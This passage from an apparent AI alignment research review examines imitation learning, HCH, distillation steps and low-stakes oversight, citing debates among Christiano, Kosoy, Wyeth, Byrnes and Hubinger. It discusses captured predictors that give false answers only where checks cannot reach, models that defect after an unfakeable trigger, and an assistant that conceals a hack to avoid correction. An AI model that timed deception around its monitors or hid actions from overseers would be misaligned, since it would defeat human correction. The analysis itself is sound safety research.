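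Kosoy later withdrew that claim. The imitator predicts the outside world separately for each copy, so 1,000 copies working for one day give hostile AI as many chances as 1,000 sessions in a row. To avoid this, the developers would have to make all the copies share one predicted day. She didn't know how to match the possible worlds around one copy with those around another.

### Hostile AI in the imagined world

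This threat differs from that of the simulators in the universal prior because the honest hypothesis itself produces the hostile text, by correctly predicting what would appear on the researcher's screen. The text isn't a captured prediction, and a more accurate imitator would only reproduce it more faithfully.

The safeguards against capture don't help much either. The mistake bound only keeps the mixture close to the honest hypothesis, and if every hypothesis assigns the same small probability to a takeover, there is no disagreement to trigger a query. Shorter sessions reduce this threat, but they don't change the starting odds between the simulation hypothesis and the honest one.

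We should expect models to predict hostile superintelligent AI before any exists. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that the training data don't need to contain any examples, and that this applies to predictions of the present as well as the future. The predicted author can also be dangerous without being superhuman. The paper's example is a human researcher who tries to do exactly what a hostile superintelligence would do, and it would be very unwise to trust that researcher.

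Selecting for success is more dangerous when success is rarer. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, the danger begins when developers ask for output beyond what people would normally produce, because other explanations of that output can then become more likely. Suppose each session has a 0.1 per cent chance that hostile AI takes over and marks its own work as a success. About 0.2 per cent of the successes come from hostile AI if the researcher succeeds half the time, but about 91 per cent do if she succeeds once in 10,000 sessions. This is consistent with Kosoy's comparison, because 10,000 repeated sessions would also contain about ten takeovers for each real success.

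### How much does a shorter session save?

In Kosoy's account, the risk from repeated sessions is roughly the total time the researcher spends thinking multiplied by the present rate of takeover. For one long prediction, the average future rate replaces the present one. Nobody knows these rates, but an example shows how much the difference could matter. If the chance of a takeover is one in 100,000 per day now and doubles every year, then ten years of thought carry these risks:

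| How the imitator predicts ten years of thought | Chance that hostile AI interferes at least once |
|---|---|
| One prediction of ten years | 99.5% |
| Ten sessions of one year | 5.1% |
| 3,650 sessions of one day | 3.6% |

(The two lower rows treat the sessions as independent.) Nearly all of the benefit comes from avoiding predictions of the distant future. Cutting the sessions from a year to a day reduces the risk only a little more, and the researcher would have to read her notes 3,650 times. Kosoy also warns that the present rate may already be considerable by the time anyone can build such an imitator, in which case even very short sessions would be risky.

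Fast progress in AI makes long sessions worse, because the attacker has whatever power AI reaches by the end of the session, while the defences are those that existed at the start. If that power doubles every year, it grows by 100 per cent during a one-year session but only about 0.2 per cent during a one-day session. Starting every session from the same date also has a drawback, because better defences take time to build even for someone who knows exactly what to build. Kosoy would therefore let the imagined researcher move the starting date forward as real defences improve.

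The total risk also depends on whether the sessions fail independently. Kosoy considers 1,000 sessions, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of a successful attack. If the sessions are independent, the chance that all of them are safe is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so the chance that at least one attack succeeds is about 63 per cent. (Kosoy's comment gives 37 per cent as the chance of failure, but that is the chance that every session is safe.) If the sessions are fully correlated, they all fail or none do, so the total risk stays at 0.1 per cent.

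How correlated the sessions are depends on the imitator's information. Every session starts from the same moment in the same world. If the imitator's information leaves open whether an attack is coming, it will predict one in some sessions and not in others, and over enough sessions it will probably predict at least one. If the information settles the question, it will predict the same outcome every time. The developers, who don't know which outcome that is, then face a 0.1 per cent risk for the whole series. Kosoy concludes that developers should give the imitator extra information about the outside world.

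Partial knowledge helps as well. Suppose the imitator can rule out an attack in 99 cases out of 100, and in the remaining case each session has a 10 per cent chance of an attack. The average is still 0.1 per cent per session, but the chance of any attack in 1,000 sessions falls to about 1 per cent. But the same information might help a patient simulator work out which answers nobody will check.

Kosoy also expects the early sessions in the series to contribute more of the risk, because the researcher can begin a later session by using what she learned in earlier ones to improve her defences.

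In HCH, the risk depends on the size of the tree. If each person spends ten minutes on a question, a tree of 1,023 people contains about seven days of thought. At a takeover rate of one in 100,000 per day, the chance that hostile AI interferes anywhere in the tree is about 0.007 per cent. A tree of ten billion people contains about 190,000 years of thought, and hostile AI would interfere at around 700 of its nodes if the draws were independent. If the imitator instead knew what would happen in those ten minutes, the risk for the whole tree would be less than one in ten million.

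### Smaller gains per distillation

Small distillation steps limit how much more capable each model is than the one before. One participant in an online discussion described the case for them as a kind of induction, in which a well-behaved model helps to train its successor. The successor is less capable than its teacher for most of its training, so the developers can instil good values during that period and then need to preserve them only through a small increase in capability. The participant thought that Claude 3 Opus, a language model from Anthropic, was good enough to start from. They also cited an experiment in which people with little expertise and AI systems with some expertise could together supervise a stronger, misaligned model.

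With a small step, the training questions also resemble the ones the new model will face, so the developers rely less on its ability to generalise. The imitator may also stay below the level at which Kosoy expects an inner reasoner with its own goals to take over the predictions.

All three reasons are more convincing for ordinary mistakes than for capture. A stronger overseer and familiar questions are little help against a patient simulator, which waits for a question that nobody checks. Whether the developers take ten steps or a thousand, an imitator still reaches the level at which an inner reasoner takes over. Small steps help only if the developers can recognise the danger and stop, because they would then overshoot by at most one small step. But they have no concrete milestone for recognising it.

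Developers can also stop improving the imitator once it predicts one person's short answers well, then add more nodes, because its task stays the same however large the tree becomes. The distilled model, however, has to become more capable each round because it must reproduce the work of a larger team. Skipping distillation avoids this, but then answering each question requires running the full tree.

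### When smaller steps add up to more risk

Suppose the developers want a total gain C, each step gains s, and each step fails with probability p(s). They need C/s steps, so while the total risk is small it is roughly

(C/s) × p(s).

Halving the size of each distillation step doubles the number of steps, so it lowers the total risk only if it reduces the risk of each step by more than half.

If we measure the gain in doublings of the team that the model imitates, going from one person to about 1,000 takes ten doublings. The table compares three assumptions about the risk, all of which put it at about 1 per cent for a full doubling.

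| Gain per step, in doublings | Number of steps | Total if risk is proportional to s | Total if risk is proportional to s² | Total if risk is proportional to s², plus a fixed 0.01% per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10% | 10% | 10.1% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 10% | 1% | 2% |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 10% | 0.1% | 10.1% |

With the fixed risk included, the safest step is about a tenth of a doubling, which makes the team about 7 per cent larger. Making the steps ten times smaller than this increases the risk as much as making them ten times larger.

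Different columns probably apply to different failures. Errors from unfamiliar questions might shrink quickly as the step gets smaller, since a slightly larger team asks mostly familiar questions. Other failures could happen in any training run, however little the model gains, so each extra step adds another chance for them to occur. For example, developers might introduce a software fault, or the student might pick up a hidden trait from its teacher's output, as in the experiments on subliminal learning.

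Capture doesn't fit any column well. The formula treats failures as roughly independent. But as long as every round uses the same prior, a simulation hypothesis that wins in one round would probably win in all of them, regardless of step size. Smaller steps then wouldn't reduce the risk of capture, though extra rounds would add little to it.

### Wyeth's slightly smarter advisor

*Alignment Proposal* (Wyeth, 2025) presents a plan built around small steps, called "adversarially robust augmentation and distillation". Wyeth worked on it with Abram Demski and used some of Demski's ideas. The plan also draws heavily on HCH and iterated amplification, though Wyeth considers their existing forms "highly unstable and doomed".

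The plan starts with a principal, a person whose values the developers endorse. The developers train an advisor slightly smarter than the principal, and a strict protocol limits which advice the principal may ask for and use. The developers record what the principal does with the advisor's help and train a successor to imitate that behavior. The successor becomes the new principal, gets a slightly smarter advisor of its own, and the process repeats.

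Unlike in iterated amplification, the extra ability comes from ordinary AI training, which the developers stop early. The protocol should guarantee that using the advice it permits won't leave the principal worse off on average, even if the advisor is hostile.

Wyeth illustrates this with a gamble. The principal can take 6 dollars or a ticket drawn at random from ten numbered ones. Each ticket is equally likely to pay 10 dollars or nothing, and finding out which requires reversing a calculation that is hard to reverse. Without advice, the gamble is worth 5 dollars on average, so the principal should take the 6 dollars.

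If the advisor proves that seven of the ten tickets pay, the gamble is worth at least 7 dollars and the principal should accept. If the advisor proves only that five pay, the principal should be careful, because a hostile advisor might have checked all ten, found only five winners, and hidden the losers to make a gamble worth only 5 dollars look attractive.

Suppose the other five tickets use a calculation that even the advisor can't reverse. The advisor can't have hidden bad news about them, so each still has an even chance of paying. The gamble is worth $7.50, and the principal should take it. But the principal has to know what the advisor can't do. A much smarter advisor could have reversed the harder calculation too and kept the results to itself. The plan therefore needs a small gap in ability, and Wyeth thinks overshooting is much more dangerous than undershooting. He calls for rigorous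 tests of each advisor's abilities.

The early protocols would be extremely restrictive. Wyeth imagines the advisor locked in a small dark room, where it receives statements to prove and returns proofs that a computer checks. The principal learns only whether a proof arrived, which is one bit of information per request. Later protocols might allow less formal advice, if the principal can justify it. A slightly smarter advisor could also help prepare for the next one, for instance by finding security flaws in the software that will contain it.

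Wyeth estimates a 25 per cent chance of catastrophic failure even if the developers do everything right, though he thinks the failure might happen near human level and be recoverable. If that risk were spread evenly over ten independent steps, each step would have about a 2.8 per cent chance of failure.

Wyeth worries that advisors from different rounds might cooperate to manipulate the principal. In the comments on his proposal, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected that the advisors might not need to negotiate, because they could all have the same bad goal. Wyeth thought this very unlikely, since the advisors would come from separate training runs. His reply is reasonable for goals that arise by accident, but simulation hypotheses could favour the same goal in every run, because each run would draw on the same prior.

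Wyeth has since added a note doubting that the plan is workable as it stands. A language model does an enormous amount of computation during training and stores the results in its weights along with its knowledge, so limiting how long the advisor can think about a question doesn't limit what it has already computed. The principal can no longer be sure which calculations are beyond the advisor, and this undermines the argument about the hard tickets. Wyeth still thinks the plan may be a useful simplification of the alignment problem for theoretical work.

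### Can an imitator keep learning?

Byrnes's main objection was to the distillation step. He accepted that imitation can capture a snapshot of a person, but doubted that it can capture how she learns and figures things out over weeks and months. If he is right, replacing the principal with an imitator would be what he called "a giant and unrecoverable step backwards in capabilities". The size of the step would also be hard to control. If a system keeps learning, tests can't show how good it will be at cybersecurity until it has studied the subject for a long time.

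Byrnes developed the objection in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026). Suppose a transformer watches another program learn an Atari game from scratch over a million rounds of practice, and the developers then freeze the transformer's weights. The original program improved by repeatedly changing its own weights, and the transformer would have to reproduce the effect of those changes without changing its own. An ideal inductor could do this because its hypotheses include the original learning program, but Byrnes doesn't expect a trained transformer to contain anything close to that program.

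His human example is Joe, who spends a month learning category theory, a branch of mathematics. A language model can imitate Joe before or after that month, since its training data include text by plenty of people with either level of knowledge. But Byrnes argues that it can't imitate the learning itself well enough to work for years on a new field that those data don't cover.

Commenters replied that a model could write notes for itself as it works. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which developers remove all linear algebra from a model's training data and then give it textbooks on the subject. The ideas in the textbooks build on one another, and the model has to make sense of them again, with the same weights, each time it produces a small piece of text. He predicted that it would fail at difficult questions that go beyond the books, and that it would find its own notes no easier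 to understand than the books. Nobody has run this experiment. One critic thought that a future model could learn to write explanations suited to itself that it could absorb quickly. Another argued that the limit comes from transformers, not from imitation, because transformers can perform only a fixed number of steps in sequence each time they produce a piece of text.

One commenter offered experiments with game-playing agents as a counterexample. Byrnes asked whether the imitator ever discovered better strategies than any it had seen. He proposed cutting off the record before the original agent reaches its best performance, then checking whether the imitator keeps improving. The commenter eventually agreed that the graph they were discussing didn't show such improvement.

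Wyeth replied that humans learn, so a good enough imitation of a human should learn too. In the comments on his proposal, he conceded that today's imitation learning isn't faithful enough for the full plan. He expects that somebody will have to solve continual learning before language models reach human-level general ability, and that the solution will probably work for imitators as well. The imitator might have to update its weights while running, but the developers would still train it only to match what a human does.

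Byrnes accepted that developers might combine imitation with some other method of continual learning, but he worried that Wyeth's safety argument, which relies on Cohen and Hutter's case for pure imitation, would no longer apply. If developers train a Pac-Man player on people who are kind to the ghosts and then let it keep learning from the score, it will soon stop being kind. Wyeth answered that he wouldn't use a second objective like the score. His plan therefore needs an imitator that keeps learning as a person does and never learns anything else, and neither he nor Byrnes could point to an existing example.

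Byrnes also asked why anyone would need advisors if such an imitator were possible, since the developers could run a million copies of one safe researcher at 100 times normal speed. Wyeth thought it would be hard to imitate someone faithfully for 1,000 years, since no human has lived that long. He thought many shorter runs in parallel would be powerful, but he expected them to cost far more than rival systems of similar ability. He also wanted a route to ability well beyond a human's.

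HCH consists of many short runs in parallel, so it doesn't need an imitator that learns for months. But Byrnes's argument limits how short the sessions can be. He thinks a person who doesn't know linear algebra would gain little from notes from her future self, because she would still need weeks to learn the ideas. If a problem requires a concept that takes a month to master, a researcher who starts fresh every morning will never learn that concept, however good her notes are.

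Developers could make the sessions a few months long. At the rates in the earlier example, this would add little risk from hostile AI, but it would require an imitator that can reproduce months of learning, and checking it against the real person even once would take months. If they keep the sessions short, the person they imitate must already know the subject, and the tree will struggle with any problem that requires learning a new subject.

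## What is gained by keeping every imitated step low-stakes?

If no single answer can do much harm, developers can let the imitator make a few mistakes and correct it afterwards, which may take far less human effort than preventing every mistake. In the running example, a learner that must never be wrong has to ask the human roughly a million questions, while one that is allowed to make mistakes makes at most 20 on the answers that developers check. Christiano generalized the idea in 2021, proposing that researchers first try to solve alignment for settings where no small number of decisions matters much.

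### Christiano's definition

In a low-stakes setting, people care only about the average quality of a system's decisions over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. This condition is demanding because it requires, for example, that all the AI systems in the world together can't quickly corrupt the training process or seize resources from people. If they try, the developers' continued retraining changes their behaviour before anything irreversible happens.

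In the formal version, a system receives inputs x₁ to x_T and gives outputs y₁ to y_T. Let U_t(y) be the expected value of the outcome if the system outputs y at step t and an aligned system makes every decision after that. Let ρ be the largest difference that the choice of output at any one step can make to this value. Finally, let k be the delay, in steps, before a system trained on the data from one decision can make another. The goal is for the total value to fall short of what an aligned system would achieve by no more than a constant times

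ρ × k × √T.

The product ρk is roughly the damage that systems can do before retraining corrects them. If the constant is 1, a system that makes a million decisions with a delay of one step loses at most 1,000ρ, or a thousandth of ρ per decision. With a delay of 1,000 steps, the limit rises to a million times ρ. A system could lose that much only by making every decision as badly as possible, so the guarantee is useless until the system has made many more decisions. After a trillion, the average loss is again at most a thousandth of ρ.

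### Why the average loss shrinks

Regret is how far a learner's total result falls short of what a comparison model would have achieved. Christiano's argument divides regret into one loss per decision.

Suppose an aligned system would produce an outcome worth 100 over three decisions. The real system's first answer is poor, so that even with an aligned system in charge from then on, the outcome would be worth only 97. Its second answer is as good as the aligned system's, and its third reduces the value to 92. The three losses are 3, 0 and 5, and they add up to the total regret of 8. This works for any number of steps because each decision starts from the value that the previous one left. If y*_t is the aligned system's output at step t,

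regret = sum over t of [U_t(y*_t) − U_t(y_t)].

If developers could score each output by its U, they would therefore only need a training method that keeps the total loss small. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, adjusts the network slightly after each scored example. If the loss is convex, meaning roughly bowl-shaped, the regret is provably at most a constant times √T. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision approaches that of the best model in the comparison.

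The theorem doesn't require later questions to resemble earlier ones. If the questions change, the system may answer badly for a while, but the total loss from adapting is limited. However, training must continue throughout deployment. The imitator designed by Cohen and colleagues also keeps learning as it acts, and they contrast this with the common practice of separating training from deployment.

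The theorem doesn't cover neural networks, because their losses aren't convex, but Christiano still expects something similar to hold for them. He argues that if gradient descent fails to find the best network, this handicaps aligned and unaligned systems alike, so an aligned model should be compared with the best model that training can find. Any satisfactory alignment method also needs an explanation of why an aligned model isn't much harder to find than an unaligned one, and that explanation would supply most of what the argument needs. He adds that the experiments he knows of are consistent with this view, and that he would change his mind if others weren't.

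These reasons for optimism don't amount to a proof. One commenter questioned the comparison, because the alternative to deploying a network may be a human or some other system that does better than any network the developers can train. Christiano concedes that nobody can calculate the true U, since the effects of a decision may take years to appear. He would settle for doing as well as an aligned model in expectation, judged by what people know at the time.

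### Twenty mistakes or a million queries

For captured imitators, the mistake bound is stronger than the √T limit because it doesn't grow with the number of decisions. In the running example, the bound stays at 20 checked mistakes however long the imitator is used.

Developers don't have to check every answer to benefit from the mistake bound. Suppose they check a random 1 per cent. Each wrong answer then has a 1 per cent chance of counting towards the 20, so on average the imitator can give at most

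20 ÷ 0.01 = 2,000

wrong answers over its whole life. Christiano made the same point about regret in an earlier discussion: scoring a random fraction of decisions multiplies the limit on expected regret by one over that fraction. The simulators can choose when to give false answers, but this doesn't change the average as long as they can't foresee the checks. They could be lucky, but the chance of more than 5,000 wrong answers is below one in a million.

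If one wrong answer can do at most a millionth of the harm that the developers would tolerate in total, 2,000 of them do at most 0.2 per cent of it. The same calculation for other starting odds shows how much difference the logarithm makes:

| Lead of simulation over the honest hypothesis | Most checked mistakes | Queries if no mistake is allowed | Expected wrong answers with 1% checked | Harm, as a share of what is tolerable |
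|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 10 | about 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 20 bits | 20 | about a million | 2,000 | 0.2% |
| 40 bits | 40 | about a trillion | 4,000 | 0.4% |
| 100 bits | 100 | about 10³⁰ | 10,000 | 1% |

The last row shows the case that Christiano feared would make the querying method unworkable. If every step is low-stakes, the same lead causes only 1 per cent of the tolerable harm. The developers also avoid the risk that every system stops at once to ask, because an uncertain system can give its most probable answer and carry on.

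The table compares mistakes with queries, which are different kinds of burden. People have to check answers even when they turn out to be right, and must keep checking for as long as the imitator is in use, because the bound doesn't limit when the mistakes will occur. If they check 1 per cent of answers, a system that answers 100 million questions needs a million checks, about as many as the queries it was meant to avoid. If the developers accept an expected harm of 10 per cent of the tolerable amount, they can check just one answer in 5,000, or 20,000 of the 100 million.

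The advantage also depends on the learner weighing all its hypotheses together. In the comments on michaelcohen's announcement of the querying imitator, Cohen pointed out that a learner that follows only the most probable hypothesis has a much worse limit, inversely proportional to the honest hypothesis's weight. About 1.05 million rivals could then lead in turn, each until a check catches it giving false answers. At 100 wrong answers per rival, the total is about 105 million, which could do about 105 times the tolerable harm. Cohen thought such an orderly series of failures "pretty preposterous" in practice, since one ordinary observation would probably contradict at least half of the models ahead of the true one. Christiano expected competent treacherous models to avoid such errors. Hubinger suggested that gradient descent behaves roughly like a learner that follows one hypothesis, so real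 networks may not get the logarithmic limit.

### What has to be true for the calculation to hold

The figure of 0.2 per cent depends on five conditions: the simulators can't predict the checks, the checks are correct, retraining happens promptly, the honest hypothesis is among those the learner considers, and the harm from each step really is capped.

The protection from low stakes fails most directly when simulators can foresee which answers will be checked. Suppose the developers never check answers that involve confidential documents, and these make up one answer in a thousand. Simulators who can recognise them could give a million false answers in a billion without any of them being checked, and so do all the harm that the developers would tolerate. Deciding at random after each answer whether to check it prevents this only if every kind of answer can be checked.

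Random checks address a problem that testing before deployment can't solve. Kosoy suggested running a system in many synthetic environments, so that the chance of a later failure falls in proportion to the number of runs. Hubinger replied that this works against random defection but not against a model that defects only after seeing a sign the testers can't fake, such as the factors of RSA-2048, a number chosen for being hard to factor. If the developers check a random share of real answers, they also check some answers given after the sign appears. The model could still defect on a sign that the checks have weakened or stopped, which Hubinger also lists as a possible trigger.

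The checks must also record what the human would really have said. If the honest hypothesis is certain of her answers, one mistyped record eliminates it. If it allows for typing errors in 1 per cent of yes-or-no answers, it survives, but each error shifts the odds by a factor of 99 towards a rival that predicted the error. Three such errors would restore the rival's lead of nearly a million to one, so simulators who could cause or predict recording errors could undo all the progress from 20 checked mistakes. The human should also answer before she sees the imitator's answer, because a persuasive false answer could lead her to give the same one and so make the prediction correct.

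Slow retraining loosens the mistake bound, as late feedback does. If the developers retrain after every 1,000 answers, the bound is 20,000 wrong answers, which would cause 2 per cent of the tolerable harm. With batches of 50,000, the bound allows 100 per cent. A batch includes the answers of every copy in use, so if a million copies each answer one question before the next update, the bound allows twenty times the tolerable harm.

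In the earlier discussion, one commenter pressed Christiano on this point, arguing that a model that made 1,000 fewer mistakes in training than the bound allows could still make those 1,000 after deployment. Human feedback might then be very slow compared with the AI, and developers would have to fall behind competitors or continue without enough feedback. Christiano agreed that this could happen and said it was true of any machine-learning system. He was fairly optimistic that people could teach the lowest-level model enough for it to stay reliable on new questions, particularly if the tree keeps breaking questions down until they are very simple.

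If the learner doesn't consider the honest hypothesis, the developers can compare the imitator only with the best hypothesis it does consider. If that hypothesis gets one question in 1,000 wrong, it makes a million errors over a billion questions, which could do all the tolerable harm even without any simulators. A small regret would only mean that the imitator is not much worse than that hypothesis. Christiano accepts that he needs a separate argument that some learnable model does well, and hopes to get it by showing that the subquestions in the tree are "not too hard".

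Limiting the harm that any one false answer can do matters most, because random checks mostly find false answers after the first one has had its effect. If simulators can find a single question on which a false answer would be disastrous, there is a 99 per cent chance that their answer to it won't be checked. Even a check would come too late if someone had already acted on the answer.

Harm that answers cause only in combination also counts. Suppose that ten false answers together would disable a safeguard, while any nine would do nothing. Under Christiano's definition, the tenth answer counts as causing the whole harm, because even an aligned system couldn't prevent it afterwards. It would therefore be wrong to assume that this step can cause at most a millionth of the tolerable harm, however harmless each answer looks by itself. Another commenter in the earlier discussion gave the example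 of a computer program, in which one wrong character can make everything else useless.

A tree can also create high stakes where the outside task has none. Christiano told a commenter that low stakes should be a property of the problem in the world, and that designers have to deal with any high stakes their own algorithm creates internally. In HCH, a captured answer near the top could change the instructions for a thousand helpers. Each helper might then answer exactly as the human would given those instructions, so checking their answers would reveal nothing. The harm from the first false answer would include everything the helpers did because of it.

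*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) also relies on a low-stakes setting, where unacceptable harm takes many bad actions. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and this one concerns systems trained through debates between AIs. In a high-stakes setting, developers can no longer rely on continued training to keep the error rate steady, so they can't rule out that a model behaved well during training only for show. The sketch adds that developers may need evidence that the system won't disable the training itself. For high-stakes uses, it suggests applying similar techniques to proposed actions before anyone carries them out.

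### Is capture a fault of the objective or of the model?

Christiano hopes that low stakes leave developers with the main problem of finding a good training objective. Whether this problem includes captured predictions depends on whether they are failures of outer or inner alignment. An objective is *outer aligned* if a system that achieved it perfectly would be trying to do what people want. *Inner alignment* concerns whether the trained model pursues that objective.

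In his overview of eleven proposals, Hubinger treated capture as a fault of the objective. A reader asked why, because it sounded like a classic inner failure in which the developers wanted unbiased predictions but got something that only looked like a predictor for a while. Hubinger answered that he was judging objectives by their best possible solution. For a prediction task, that should be something like Bayesian inference with the universal prior, so if that prior is malign, perfect prediction is malign too. He agreed with the reader's summary that this was a case of getting what you asked for and finding that it isn't good.

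*Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* disputes this classification because imitating a person is also prediction, so Hubinger's reasoning would also count against imitative amplification, which he considered probably outer aligned. The paper then applies his definition of optimal performance, which is the best possible loss on every example the model ever meets. A captured prediction is wrong about what the human would say, so a model that makes one is not optimal. The difficulty is that developers can't tell an optimal model from one that has only been right so far. In the comments, Rohin Shah reached the same conclusion with a shorter argument. He said that the universal prior stops being malign with unlimited data, so capture happens only when learning falls short of the optimum.

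The opposing view still has some force. Another commenter under *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* argued that "prediction" isn't a definite objective until someone chooses a prior, and that some priors may reward malign models. If the objective is to be right about the actual future, it is harmless, but then the whole problem of predicting well becomes part of inner alignment. *Formal inner alignment prospectus* discusses hostile agents inside a predictor that succeed only because its prior and objective mishandle self-fulfilling predictions or bargains with outside agents. It regards these as outer failures "in an important sense", since the developers haven't correctly specified what they want.

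For an imitator that answers short questions, the inner classification seems right. The human's answer to each question is a definite target, and she can supply it without seeing the prediction. A captured answer scores badly whenever the developers check it, and because they check at random, any answer could be scored. Retraining then removes the simulators' influence after only limited harm, and the developers don't need to find a hidden agent or prove that none exists. Christiano's claim therefore holds for capture if the five conditions hold. If some answers can never be checked, or one answer can do irreparable harm, a good objective isn't enough.

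Even when every step is low-stakes, finding the right objective is a large problem. One commenter on Christiano's proposal noted that the system no longer has to generalise far beyond its training, but the training signal does, because it must reward the right behaviour in every new situation. Christiano describes a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps over thousands of days. AI could still gradually ruin such a world if people didn't understand the purpose of each step. Checking the AI's answers against the human overseer's wouldn't prevent this if she would have approved every step.

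## Can important work be divided into low-stakes steps?

Important work can be divided into low-stakes steps only if no small group of steps can determine the result. When thousands of steps serve one decision, somebody acts on the last answer, and that answer can cause all the harm by itself. Developers can restore some of the protection, but the fixes work best when the steps are very small, and people may not be able to do important work that way.

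### Ten thousand steps, one recommendation

Suppose a transit authority will build whichever route a tree of 10,000 imitated steps recommends. The last step can reverse the recommendation regardless of the other 9,999 results, so ρ, the stake of a single step in Christiano's low-stakes limit ρk√T, is the whole stake. With a delay of one step and a constant of 1, the limit is then 100 times the stake, which is more than could be lost. It would be 1 per cent of the stake if each step could affect only a ten-thousandth of it.

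A low error rate doesn't help either. An imitator that errs at random on one step in 10,000 gets the last step wrong in about one tree in 10,000. A captured imitator with the same error rate can give its one false answer at the last step of every tree, making every recommendation wrong even though 99.99 per cent of steps are right. In the running example, where developers check 1 per cent of answers, the limit of 2,000 expected wrong answers would allow 2,000 wrong routes.

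### Moving the stake off the last step

Developers could put the final question to several imitators and take the majority answer. This relies on the imitators failing independently, but captured imitators with a common prior might fail together. They would also read the same reports from the level below, so one false report could mislead all of them.

Giving the last step to the real human is safer. If each person asks ten subquestions, a tree of about this size has one step at the top, then 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 on the levels below. The top three levels contain 111 steps, which real people could do in under 19 hours at ten minutes each. Simulators couldn't choose any of those answers, but they could choose the contents of the 1,000 reports below. If the people above average the reports, one false report counts for only a thousandth of the result. But a single report warning that the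 harbour tunnel will flood may decide the final answer. The harm a step can do depends on both its place in the tree and how people use its answer.

Random expert review works well when an attacker needs many false answers. If an attacker needs at least Z false answers to change the recommendation, and experts check a random 1 per cent of answers before anyone acts, the chance that all Z escape review is 0.99 to the power Z. That is 99 per cent if one false answer is enough, 37 per cent if the attacker needs 100, and 0.7 per cent if the attacker needs 500. These figures hold only if the experts finish in time and recognise the false answers they check. An imitator's false answers are easier to recognise because the human it imitates can answer the same question from the same reports.

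The authority could instead make its decision reversible by building in stages and stopping if the results disappoint. The mistake bound in the running example is 20. If the project has 1,000 equal stages, and a reliable check follows each one, 20 mistakes lose at most 2 per cent of the stake. With ten stages the bound gives no protection, because every stage could be wrong. Staging also assumes that faults show before the next stage begins and that the authority can stop halfway without losing much. It therefore doesn't suit a tunnel, which is worth very little half-built, or the publication of a secret, which nobody can undo.

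### Knowledge that people can't use in pieces

The obvious way to raise Z is to divide the work further, so that each answer counts for less. Wei Dai's *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* and the surrounding discussion argue that this further division may destroy the abilities the tree depends on. Christiano gave Dai $5,000 for this work, the largest award in *Prize for probable problems*. Corrigibility here roughly means being helpful to the user and keeping the user in control, though Christiano uses the word a little differently.

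Wei Dai compares corrigibility to translation. A good translator can't write down everything she knows about a language. She uses much of that knowledge only when she reads a whole sentence in context, so a team whose members each see one word will translate worse than she does. Wei Dai thinks the same is true of dividing a request helpfully. A person has to picture the user, guess what the request means, weigh it against the user's other values and notice when a step would take control away from the user. She can do all this without being able to explain how, but a tree of her copies who each see only a fragment can't. The copies will take requests too literally and misread ambiguous ones without noticing the ambiguity. If asked to shorten journeys, for example, they might recommend closing the slowest stations.

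Christiano had already accepted that small pieces lose some abilities, and proposed to keep dividing tasks anyway. This produces what he calls an "impoverished overseer", who can answer only the billion most common queries. The tree would recover missing skills from outside sources, such as human translators. Wei Dai doubts this for two reasons. First, if the fragments contribute only literal-minded work, developers might as well train a model on the outside sources directly. Second, learning from an outside expert brings back the original dilemma, because long exchanges might corrupt the expert and short ones leave out much of what the expert knows.

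In reply, Christiano separated incompetence from incorrigibility. Wei Dai had imagined an assistant that, when told to make money, secretly hacks into a bank without knowing that the user would object. Christiano counts that as incompetence. The assistant would be incorrigible if it hid the hack because it knew the user would otherwise correct it. Hiding takes deliberate action, so he thinks developers have a better chance of preventing it. He hopes that if a system is competent enough and never resists correction, it is in a "basin of attraction" from which further correction leads to good outcomes. He agreed that Wei Dai's argument is relevant to both conditions, especially whether the tree would be competent enough.

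A captured imitator is incorrigible in Christiano's sense, because it hides its deviations from the people who would correct them. The basin of attraction argument therefore helps only if something else has already ruled out capture.

Christiano treats the question as open. His list of obstacles that might make the approach fail includes parts of human thought that are too big to learn safely and impossible to divide safely. In a comment on Stuart_Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), he agreed that nobody has defined corrigibility precisely. A commenter on *Prize for probable problems* raised a similar case, the idea that comes suddenly after months of thought. People can't observe the mental search that produces such ideas, so they can't delegate its parts. Christiano answered that this was the translation problem again, and that copying human expertise or delegating to a human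 raises problems that may not all have clean answers.

### How small does a piece have to be?

William Saunders's *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* treats the dilemma as a design constraint and distinguishes two kinds of overseer. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day and reads as much as she can, but one corrupted copy of her can corrupt the rest. A low-bandwidth overseer sees only inputs from a limited set, as in meta-execution. Saunders warns that people often find the scheme plausible because they imagine high bandwidth, and then take Christiano's optimism as further support, even though Christiano is mainly hopeful about low bandwidth.

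Christiano thought a set of 10⁸ possible inputs was fairly safe from attacks, but not a set of 10³⁰. For sets between those sizes, Saunders calculated that the maximum input length is between 10 and 38 words of typical English, or between two and seven words if any sequence from a 10,000-word vocabulary is possible.

Saunders also points out that if the set of inputs is finite, developers can replace the overseer with a lookup table of her answers. The table below shows how much work it would take to fill in such a lookup table, assuming 30 seconds per answer and 2,000 working hours per year.

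| Longest input, from a 10,000-word vocabulary | Possible inputs | Person-years to answer them all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 words | 10⁸ | about 420 |
| 3 words | 10¹² | about 4 million |
| 7 words | 10²⁸ | about 4 × 10²² |

A few hundred people could fill in the table described in the top row in a year or two. Because it would hold real answers, it would contain no learned predictor for simulators to capture. Allowing one more word would make this impractical, and developers would have to use an imitator again.

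Short inputs would still make the simulators' task harder. A two-word question appears in many trees, most of them unimportant. If the imitator sees only the question, any false answer it gives will appear in every tree containing that question, and ordinary checks on unimportant trees would soon find it. But this requires that the imitator have no other clue about which tree it is in, such as the date or the number of questions it has already answered.

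Saunders uses the lookup table to argue that anyone who doubts that a crowd of lookup tables could do a task should also doubt that a low-bandwidth tree could. In his view, such a system could no longer learn to reason from humans unless people first worked out explicitly how to reason, including about difficult philosophical questions. Writing the post left him more nervous about whether the approach would work.

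A commenter on *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* described the same trade-off in terms of intentions. Overseers who see more may be competent but fail to stay corrigible, while those restricted to a few queries may have the opposite problem. The commenter didn't know whether pieces of some intermediate size would let overseers be both competent and corrigible enough, and nobody in the discussion settled it.

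### Experiments with divided work

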